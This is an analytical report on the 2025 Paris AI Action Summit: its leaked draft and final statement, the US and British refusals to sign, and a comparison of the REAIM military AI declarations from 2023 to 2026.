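France had been playing down the risks of frontier models since at least the previous summer. Pouget (2024) wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had signed the Bletchley text but resisted the policies that Britain and the United States built on it. A government commission led by the summit's organiser had largely dismissed the risks as hype. It suggested that talk of extreme danger helped to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI to the dominant companies, most of them American. An American rule made computing providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and the commission saw this rule as a way to slow foreign developers down and make economic espionage easier.

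France also had commercial reasons to prefer another theme. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, and the French company Mistral had made open-source models a large part of its strategy. Pouget thought openness would appeal to the many countries that worried more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but France would first have to convince them it was not simply protecting its own companies.

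France set out the official reasons in a note to EU ministers dated 26 November 2024, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024). It began with the benefits of AI for growth, health and education, then listed "legitimate risks and concerns", including misinformation, discrimination, malicious use and a widening digital divide. The list does not include loss of control over AI systems. France proposed three main results: a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, better information and standards on the environmental effects of AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. All three became themes of the statement.

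The Paris summit was much larger than Bletchley and had a wider agenda. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley was capped at 100 people. The size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investors, and the government announced commitments worth more than €109 billion.

French officials kept safety on the summit's public agenda. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists "trusted" AI first among the priorities and presents it as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul. But according to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

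### How the draft reached the press

The first known leak came two months before the summit. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reported on 13 December that the regulatory news service MLex had seen a draft closing statement. At that stage, France hoped for an international consensus on AI governance. A new global forum would take contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of government safety institutes that leaders had proposed at the Seoul summit.

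The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, then presented drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). The Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025), lists both a draft and Austria's comments under 31 January. On 4 February the Commission submitted a "final version".

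MLex had some of the papers by that evening. In *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, Hersey (2025) cited the latest "draft EU documents" and reported that the summit had scaled back its ambitions again, on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. The UN had become more prominent and the OECD less so.

Transformer published the 30 January text in the same week, but it is unclear whether this was before or after Hersey's report. Politico had separately obtained a slide deck about a planned "AI Foundation", which governments, companies and philanthropies would fund. By 10 February, general coverage of the summit included the draft. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) noted that critics had already attacked it and reported, from unnamed sources, that the United States was unlikely to sign it as it stood. A more cautious story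 from the news agency AFP, published by Free Malaysia Today on 11 February as *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025), refers to an "alleged leaked draft". The final statement, published that day, removed any real doubt that the draft was genuine.

Transformer said only that "multiple sources" had provided its copy. The possible sources include officials from the 27 EU governments, the Commission and any other country France consulted. Hersey's February documents evidently came through EU channels, but Transformer's copy could have come from elsewhere. The French government seems unlikely to have leaked the draft deliberately, because the story embarrassed France and brought it no obvious benefit. It did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

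### The complaint about risk

Critics mainly objected that the draft barely mentioned risk. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", while "inclusive" appears five times, counting the title. France had also left out risk thresholds, although the ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them ready before the Paris summit. The draft doesn't mention the scientific report on AI safety that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley either, even though the report's first full edition came out shortly before the summit.

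Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a "wasted opportunity". An anonymous governance expert wanted governments to state that they would prepare for the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, could arrive within a few years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, made a similar complaint to AFP.

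Most of these critics work on AI safety, so their comments reflect the views of the people France had disappointed most. Nick Moës of The Future Society, another AI governance nonprofit, was more positive. He called the proposed observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", though he also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. After the summit, Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the line on information integrity, the one risk France had chosen to name, but regretted that no concrete measures came with it.

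### The draft and the published statement

Transformer reported low expectations of any substantial revision, and the draft did not change substantially. In the table, "kept" means the wording is the same in both texts.

| Subject | Draft, 30 January 2025 | Published statement, 11 February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No stated limit | A note restricts it to "civil applications and use of AI only" | Added |
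| Safety | "we note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits | Same | Kept |
| Risk | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | Same | Kept |
| Inclusion | "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | Same | Kept |
| Sustainability and energy | An observatory on AI's energy impact, with the International Energy Agency | Same | Kept |
| Labour | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | Same | Kept |
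| Governance: dialogue | "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Same, with a note referring to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process | Added |
| Governance: other forums | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" elsewhere | Same | Kept, after a change and a reversal |
| United Nations | A Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel | Same | Kept |
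| New bodies and funds | A Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, with no founders named and no budget | Same, with nine founding countries named and still no budget | Added |

Apart from the three notes, the drafters changed only "XX countries" to "over 100 countries" between these two versions. They left the mistakes in. In the draft, participants want to learn more about AI and jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories", and the published statement has the same "though" instead of "through".

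The note on civil uses appears in the text that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its cover page mentions "a minor update in the title". The note is attached to the first word of the title, so it may be that update. France's November plan had included discussions of the military use of AI, and the note made clear that the statement did not cover military use.

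The same EU text has a different sentence on governance, in which participants declare that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" instead of taking note of discussions elsewhere. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes the working group that worked on the mapping. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months. Singh, an Indian official, and Verdier, a French one, co-chaired it and released this account themselves, without needing the approval of every summit participant.

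The older sentence is back in the published statement, and the mapping is gone. A government may have objected to endorsing the group's work, or France may have had two versions in circulation and published the one that the EU did not have. Either way, EU governments seem to have approved a text one sentence different from the published one. All 27 had agreed by 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), and the next day's covering note mentions no change except to the title.

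Italy attached a reservation to its approval, saying it would decide later whether to join the Public Interest AI Platform because "there are not enough details about it available to date". The platform was probably Current AI. Eight of the nine founding countries listed in the statement also appear in Axios's account of Current AI's backers. The partnership started on the second day of the summit with $400 million from the French government and other funders, including Google and Salesforce, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025).

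Willing partners also went further on energy outside the statement, through a coalition much like the gift baskets at the 2012 nuclear summit. The French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries.

### The promise to monitor companies

At Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The sentence about these commitments is the clearest case of softening in the Paris text, and it shows why the date of a draft matters. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes an early version that MLex had seen. With the later versions, the sequence is:

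- **Early draft, date unknown:** "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments.
- **30 January:** "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".
- **7 February:** the same words as on 30 January.
- **11 February:** the same words again.

The promise to monitor was already missing from the draft of 30 January, before Transformer published anything. Hersey compares only the early draft with the final declaration, so a reader could easily think the promise was dropped in the last days, under pressure from the American delegation. The early draft might be the one MLex saw in December or one of those the Commission presented in January.

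Monitoring the commitments would have required governments to check which companies had published a framework by the deadline, whereas noting them required no action from anyone. Nonprofits ended up doing the checking. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the summit programme left out any follow-up with the companies.

The verb also has a more routine explanation. The leaders at Seoul had used "note" for the same company commitments, so a penholder facing any objection to "monitoring" could reuse wording that had already been agreed.

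The network of safety institutes also disappeared. It was to feed into the forum described in December, but the 30 January draft mentions neither.

### French design or American pressure

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, only ten days before the date on the leaked draft. If his administration caused the thin safety wording, its officials could have acted in those ten days, or France could have anticipated the administration's wishes after the November election.

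The evidence that France chose to leave safety out is older. In July 2024, before the American election, Pouget described France's reluctance to focus on frontier risks. The November note to EU ministers already had the structure of the final statement, with inclusion, sustainability and governance at its centre and no mention of losing control of AI. Axios reported that the Biden administration contributed to the drafting, but that administration had set up its own AI safety institute, so it is unlikely to have asked for the omission.

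The words that France kept also count against American pressure. According to CSIS, the Trump administration reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Someone trying to please that administration would have started by removing these. France left "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title and kept a reference to gender equality, and Hersey reported in February that the UN had gained prominence in the latest drafts. (The draft's two uses of "diversity" concern the AI ecosystem and languages, but an American official who disliked the word might not have found this reassuring.)

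American pressure may have led to the removal of the promise to monitor companies. This can't be ruled out because nobody has published the date on which the promise was removed. If it was still in the draft of 21 January, it was removed during Trump's first days in office, when American officials or companies could have asked for the change. France also had a possible motive, since insisting on monitoring would have drawn attention to its national champion, Mistral, which was among the companies that missed the Seoul deadline. No published document shows that this influenced anyone.

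The size of the summit may also explain some of the weakness. Hersey's report of 4 February described cuts to language on human rights, job protection and environmental goals, all subjects that France had wanted on the agenda. France would have had no reason to weaken those if it had been hostile only to safety, but bargaining among many governments could weaken the language on every subject. France's choice of theme is still the best explanation for why safety had so little space, and the case for American pressure rests mainly on a gap in the record.

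### What the leak changed

The leak had almost no effect on the wording, and the timetable left little room for changes. On 5 February EU officials opened a vote on the text, and the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave governments until noon the next day to answer yes or no. Officials extended the procedure twice, ultimately by only a few hours. Governments could attach statements, as Italy did, but were not invited on the form to propose edits. The few changes made after 30 January are unrelated to the complaints in Transformer, and none adds anything on frontier risk.

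Press coverage changed more, because critics could attack the actual text a week before anyone signed it. Axios and AFP both reported the criticism before the summit had produced a declaration, and the Future of Life Institute later urged countries not to sign. The reaction fits what Castle and Pelc found about a leaked trade text, but it is not a clean test, because the American and British refusals dominated the news after the statement came out.

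The effect on governments is harder to establish. Transformer suggested from the wording alone that the United States might refuse to sign, days before Axios's sources predicted the same. In the same Transformer article, Bradley argued that if the United States declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign". The idea of a joint refusal was therefore public before the summit started, but neither government necessarily got it from Transformer, since both could already have had the draft from France. International Intrigue's *Paris AI summit hangs in the balance* repeated a rumour that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, stayed away because the leak had exposed the transatlantic split, but its only evidence was talk among people at the summit.

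A leak can also make concessions harder for the penholder. Once the draft was public, anyone could have seen if France removed "inclusive" or "sustainable" to satisfy Washington, and the EU governments had already approved a text with both words in it. This may have made France less willing to compromise, though no French official has given it as a reason. Talks with Britain continued. According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, the British technology minister, Peter Kyle, told Politico on 10 February that his government "was in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French". If Britain was asking for firmer wording on security, France did not add it to the statement it published the next day.

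## Paris, February 2025: who came, who stayed away and who refused to sign

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, which France published on 11 February 2025, although both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The American vice president had addressed the summit that morning, but the British prime minister did not attend.

| Government | Most senior representative | Signed the statement |
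|---|---|---|
| India (co-chair) | Prime Minister Narendra Modi | Yes |
| European Union | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen | Yes |
| China | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Yes |
| United States | Vice President JD Vance | No |
| United Kingdom | Technology Secretary Peter Kyle | No |

Sending a senior figure did not commit a government to signing. At the earlier Bletchley summit, the United States had endorsed the declaration even though Biden did not attend.

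### Why Starmer stayed at home

Keir Starmer's decision not to attend became public on 5 February, five days before the summit opened. According to The Guardian's *Keir Starmer opts not to attend international AI summit in Paris* (2025), officials said he would concentrate on his domestic agenda. Critics had accused him of taking too many foreign trips. He planned to spend the first day of the summit on a housing-related visit, before a vote on the government's immigration bill. In Downing Street's official statement, a spokesperson mentioned none of this, but praised AI's economic potential and wished Macron a successful summit.

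The domestic explanation is believable but incomplete. The housing visit explains Starmer's absence on Monday, but the leaders' plenary began at ten on Tuesday morning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*. International Intrigue, whose reporter was at the summit, remarked on how short the flight was and passed on the rumour that Starmer cancelled because of the leaked draft.

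No official, named or unnamed, has backed that rumour. Transformer published the draft in the same week as The Guardian's report, but it is unclear which came first. Starmer also did not need a leak to learn what was in the text. His spokesman later said Britain had "worked with the French throughout this process", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. The leak could still have made a visit more awkward, because reporters in Paris would have asked Starmer whether he agreed with Macron or Vance, but he could have foreseen that question without it.

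The Guardian noted that by staying away, Starmer risked upsetting both hosts and would miss a chance to talk to people close to President Trump. In the Liberal Democrats' *AI summit* (2025), party leader Ed Davey called the decision "deeply disappointing" and argued that Britain could only shape AI by "taking our seat at the table". Kyle did represent Britain, but a technology secretary gets less attention than a prime minister.

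### What the Americans objected to

By the first day of the summit, Transformer and Axios had both suggested that the United States was unlikely to sign. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that day that the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity), environmental impacts or the United Nations.

France had already left out existential risk for its own reasons. To meet the other two demands, it would have had to change the title and cut both the observatory on AI's energy use and the UN's planned dialogue on AI governance. Those changes would have removed the core of the text.

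Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report, carried a second account, from an official of a signatory country who was present for the talks. The official said language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. Two newspapers with different sources thus reported the same kind of objection, to international bodies having a role in governing AI. This is the best supported of the reported American reasons, though no American official stated it on the record that day. Neither government immediately explained its decision, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

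Most observers therefore looked for the reasons in Vance's speech, which lasted about fifteen minutes. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he told the hall, contrasting this with the safety theme of Bletchley. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he announced four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
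- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
- The administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", because AI would make people more productive and not replace them.

He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation", and its privacy law, the GDPR, for imposing compliance costs on smaller firms. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He offered to cooperate if international rules would "foster" AI technology instead of strangling it, and hoped that more of the summit's conversations would take on a "deregulatory flavor".

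None of this is an objection to a particular line of the Paris statement, which is non-binding and regulates nothing. Vance and the statement were fairly close on two subjects. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, observe that the signatories also wanted AI to benefit workers and warned against market concentration, while Vance complained that big incumbents ask for safety rules to keep competitors out. But they suggest that some people might read the call for AI to be inclusive and to follow international frameworks as the "ideological bias" Vance condemned, and that "sustainable" is hard to reconcile with his wish for much more energy. This is a reasonable account of why his government disliked the text, but it is based on three Oxford academics' reading of a speech. Vance may simply have thought that an American signature on a French document about inclusion was not worth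 explaining at home.

Vance left after speaking. CSIS reports that he did not stay to hear von der Leyen, who spoke next. He also missed the group photograph at the end, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025). But he dined with Macron on the Monday, and *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he held separate talks with Macron and von der Leyen.

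### Why China could sign

Zhang Guoqing sat a few yards away when Vance warned that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never pay off in the long term. Vance did not name China, but he mentioned surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, two of its best-known technology exports. Zhang outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley, yet he kept a low profile. International Intrigue reported that he had no major speech planned, and eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reported that he expressed China's willingness to share its achievements in AI.

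China surprised some observers by signing, according to Hallam. It had declined to sign at Seoul nine months earlier. But the Paris text was much easier for Beijing to accept. It favoured open models, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) notes that China promotes open-source AI, arguing that accessibility will spread the benefits. The Paris text also had nothing like the Seoul ministers' passages on weapons and on models escaping human control. MLex reported that one Chinese envoy disparaged the international safety report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, so the thin safety wording is unlikely to have bothered the delegation.

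Signing also benefited China diplomatically. Because the United States refused to sign, China could look like the more cooperative of the two leading AI powers on the day Vance was telling other countries not to trust China.

### Britain's reasons

On the Tuesday, Downing Street at first refused to comment on "live" discussions in Paris, saying only that Britain signs what is in its national interest. By 16:54, when LBC published *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a spokesman had said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

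Both complaints describe real gaps in the text. On governance, the signatories took note of discussions in other forums and supported two UN bodies that did not yet exist, without saying which body should do what. On security, they did not mention chemical and biological weapons, which ministers had discussed at Seoul. Limiting the statement to civil uses of AI does not justify that omission, because the earlier summits had the same limit and a terrorist misusing a commercial model is still a security problem.

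A gap in the declaration is still a weak reason for refusing to sign, because Britain could have signed and said in public that it wanted more. The government told the BBC that it "agreed with much of" the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

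Other British explanations were no clearer. The responsible minister said there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to MLex's *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. A government source told The Guardian that the text was not strong enough on security, while a person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". These two complaints are hard to reconcile, especially about a text with no obligations, though different people in London may well have held each view. The next day the communities minister, Alex Norris, gave an interviewer a stock answer, saying the government had decided on the basis of "what's best for the British people", as LBC reported.

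The phrase "inclusive and sustainable" poorly explains Britain's refusal to sign, although *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes both refusals to it. At the same summit, Britain joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and backed a separate statement on cybersecurity.

### Did Britain follow Washington?

Downing Street repeatedly denied that Britain was following the American lead on the declaration. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said on the Tuesday, and Norris repeated the denial on Sky News. When The Guardian asked whether Britain had wanted to follow the US, Starmer's spokesperson professed not to know what Washington's position on the text was, or the reasons for it.

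That last answer is hard to believe if taken literally. Axios had reported the likely American refusal the day before, news agencies were repeating it on Tuesday morning, and Vance had just given his speech. The spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had not formally notified London. Officials often give such answers to avoid a question, and this one does not prove that the two governments had coordinated.

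The timing fits the rumours but proves little. Confirmation of the British refusal came soon after Vance's speech, and the detailed reasons followed later in the afternoon. A government waiting to see what the Americans did would have acted this way, but so would one that negotiated with the French until the last moment and then gave up, because the list of signatories was due that day in either case. Kyle had said on the Monday that talks with France were continuing.

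Britain had reasons to stay close to Washington. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, and the BBC understood that London would not immediately retaliate. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". In an earlier version of the same article, the MP named OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as companies that might cut off the British AI Safety Institute's access to their latest models. The institute needed that access to do its work, and companies gave it voluntarily. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign for preserving opportunities to work with "our US partners".

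However, Britain was moving towards security anyway. CSIS notes that the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute only days after the summit. The new name matches the reason Downing Street gave for not signing, and officials are very unlikely to have devised the policy on the afternoon of 11 February. The change would also have pleased the Americans, who were rumoured in Paris to be about to rename their own institute. CSIS says the British and American refusals had "very different" reasons.

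Tasioulas and colleagues think Britain refused to sign both to align strategically with the United States and because it already preferred less precautionary rules than the EU's. The most specific version of this account appears in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, which cites reports that London saw sense in a joint declaration only if the United States, as the leading AI nation, supported it too. This fits the evidence better than the idea that Britain simply obeyed Washington. Britain had real complaints about the text but mostly agreed with it, and would probably have signed if the United States had. Without American support, the declaration was worth less to Britain and signing it had a downside. This account is the most likely one, but no document or named official confirms it.

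### How 61 signatories came to look like a failure

Published counts of how many countries signed differ. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) took its figure from AFP. The BBC and The Guardian reported 60. Computer Weekly reported 61 countries, CSIS reported 61 "countries and regional blocs", and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories.

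Some of the confusion came from the host. The Élysée's first list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, which leaves 57. The numbering then continues through fifteen organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the African Union Commission. More countries evidently joined later. Climate Action counts 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 63.

The first list was also less diverse than its length suggests, because the 27 EU members on it had approved the text as a bloc. But the other thirty states included China, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, a much broader group than the ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul.

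The coverage was about the absence of the United States and Britain. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and were also missing from the first Paris list, but hardly anyone cared. The United States mattered because it was home to most of the companies building frontier models. Vance claimed that over half of the roughly $700 billion expected to go into AI in 2028 would be spent there. An AI agreement without it is like an oil agreement without the largest producers. Britain's absence was notable because it had started the summits. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said Britain's refusal to sign risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

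Critics could also judge France by its own goal, which was to get as many nations as possible to agree on one text. France had kept the wording general. Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted by Euronews (2025), said that drafting with so many countries often yields "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Governments usually accept a weak statement to get unanimity, but France did not get it.

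French officials played the matter down. Even before the text came out, International Intrigue reported that Macron's team was talking down the declaration's importance, and took this as a sign that they did not expect everyone to sign. On the Tuesday the Élysée said that more countries might join in the following hours. More did, as the later counts show, but the two most important holdouts did not. The Élysée also announced that India would host the next summit, which turned attention to the future of the series.

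Macron answered Vance's argument in his closing address, after Vance had left. He said he too favoured cutting red tape, but that people would reject AI they could not trust, so "we need these rules for AI to move forward". Modi had made a similar case just before Vance spoke, calling for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards". The Wire cited the contrast between his appeal and the refusals to sign as evidence of how little consensus there was. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end, so that governments could concentrate on the UN's work and other existing commitments.

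An article from eTrade for all argued that the summit only looked like a diplomatic failure and had brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate by shifting it from AI safety to innovation and the public good. Tasioulas and colleagues also welcomed the move away from existential threats but regretted the lack of a shared democratic position on regulation. Whether the statement failed depends partly on whether one thinks the Bletchley agenda was worth continuing.

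### The companies and the money

The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came to Paris, but none of their companies signed. Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, was the only AI company on the Élysée's first list of signatories. The others had little reason to sign a text that placed no obligations on them, and American companies would have risked irritating their government.

According to CSIS, many of the companies had kept their Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, but none presented its framework at the official event, where they talked about innovation and showed new products instead. RUSI reports that participants hastily arranged presentations on safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the organisers confined discussion of the international safety report to a back room. OpenAI was also distracted by Elon Musk's bid to buy the company, which had just become public,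 and its global affairs chief spent part of the summit telling reporters that OpenAI was not for sale.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Campaigners from nonprofits had been saying much the same since the leak, but the criticism meant more coming from the head of a company that was building AI systems. RUSI quotes him as expecting AI better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026, and "almost certainly" by 2030. Someone who believed that would have found a promise to study AI's effects on jobs far too small a response. Vance, however, claimed that calls for safety rules come from incumbents who stand to gain from them, and an administration that thought this way was unlikely to be impressed by Amodei's criticism.

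Investment gave the host a second measure of success. France announced €109 billion for itself, and von der Leyen highlighted an initiative in which more than sixty European companies and investors pledged €150 billion for AI. She said the Commission would add €50 billion, for a total of €200 billion. CSIS does not say how far the French and European totals overlap, and pledges spread over several years are easier to announce than to deliver. But an investment total has a political advantage over a declaration, because no foreign government can undermine it by refusing to sign.

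Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and funds were "far more important than the communique", singling out Current AI and the sustainability coalition. Macron appealed directly to investors, boasting about French nuclear electricity with the line "plug, baby, plug", adapted from Trump's slogan about drilling for oil.

### What Vance gained by coming

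The United States could have stayed away from Paris, as it later did from the G20 summit in Johannesburg. Attending gave Vance a large audience on his first foreign trip as vice president. Macron, Modi, von der Leyen and Zhang were all in the city, and news reports of the declaration included his attack on European regulation alongside the list of signatories. If the United States had stayed away, other people would have been left to explain its position, and its break with the Biden administration's approach would have been less clear. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called the speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from that administration.

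Vance also kept the benefits of staying away, because he accepted no wording and avoided the group photograph. He could tell supporters at home that he had gone to Paris and said no, which is useful in the domestic half of Putnam's two-level game. The visit gave him no visible influence over the statement's wording, but he did not need any, because refusing to sign lowered the statement's value more than an edit would have.

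Starmer's position was weaker. Britain had its own objection, that there was too little about security in the text, which was close to what Amodei and the safety campaigners were saying. Starmer could have made that argument on stage before anyone knew who had signed. Instead, a spokesman made it in London several hours after Vance's speech, and reporters treated it mainly as a clue to whether Britain was following the Americans. Staying away spared Starmer a public choice between Macron and Trump, but once Britain withheld its signature, people assumed he had sided with Trump.

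## The summits on military AI, 2023 to 2026

The Paris statement of February 2025 covered only civil uses of AI. Governments discuss military uses at a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Netherlands created the series to extend the discussion beyond lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, and to include companies and researchers. Every state may attend except Russia, which the organisers have not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

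The hosts have put three texts to governments: the Call to Action at The Hague in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. All three are non-binding and open for signature. Because they cover much the same subjects, REAIM is a good case for studying how a summit text's wording affects the number of signatories, though changes in governments and alliances between the summits complicate the comparison.

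### Attendance and signatures

| Summit | States attending | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 80 | About 60 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, later 45 | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |

Counts of the signatories at The Hague differ slightly. Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* reported 60, Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported more than 60, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reported 57. All three list the United States and China as signatories. Twenty other governments attended without signing, and Courthouse News could not establish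 why at the time.

The figure of 61 for Seoul comes from the host government, in the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The attendance figure also comes from the ministry, through Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China was one of roughly 30 governments that sent a representative but did not support the text, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that India and Israel also attended without signing.

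At A Coruña, 35 of 85 countries had signed by the closing day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. (Of the two earlier texts, China had stayed out of only Seoul's, though the story implies it had stayed out of both.) Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories. The host's online list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 names.

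About three quarters of the countries at The Hague signed, as did just under two thirds of those at Seoul. At A Coruña, 41 percent had signed by the closing day, and later signatures brought the total to about half the number of countries that attended.

### How the wording changed

The table compares REAIM's Call to Action (2023) with its Blueprint, in *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), and its Pathways (2026).

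| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions"; human oversight is important | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | "Human control and involvement" in all actions critical to a decision to use them | Nothing |
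| Testing | A warning that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | A commitment to discuss measures such as "rigorous testing and evaluation" | Build testing into policy, doctrine and procurement, and link each system to the uses for which it was tested |
| Legal review | Nothing | "Encourage the development of effective legal review procedures" | "Conduct legal reviews" of weapons and methods of warfare that use AI |

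The wording on testing and legal review became firmer with each summit. A legal review checks whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. At The Hague, states did not mention it. In Seoul they encouraged each other to develop procedures for it, and in A Coruña they invited each other to carry it out. The Pathways also includes practical items with no equivalent in the earlier texts, such as audit trails, incident reports and a national official in charge of responsible military AI.

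Between Seoul and A Coruña, however, the drafters dropped the strongest language on force. Neither "human control" nor "use of force" appears in the Pathways. Its clearest sentence on human judgement is about decision support systems, which advise people but do not fire weapons. The next sentence says human involvement should be "appropriate" and lists factors to consider, including training, fatigue and the risks and benefits.

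The sentence on nuclear weapons disappeared. RSIS did not find this surprising, because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they use them. All of them either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons or abstained. But this explains only part of the change, since the United States and Britain, which both have nuclear weapons, had accepted the sentence at Seoul, where Britain was a co-host. Either some of these governments had become less willing to accept the sentence, or Spain expected objections and left it out.

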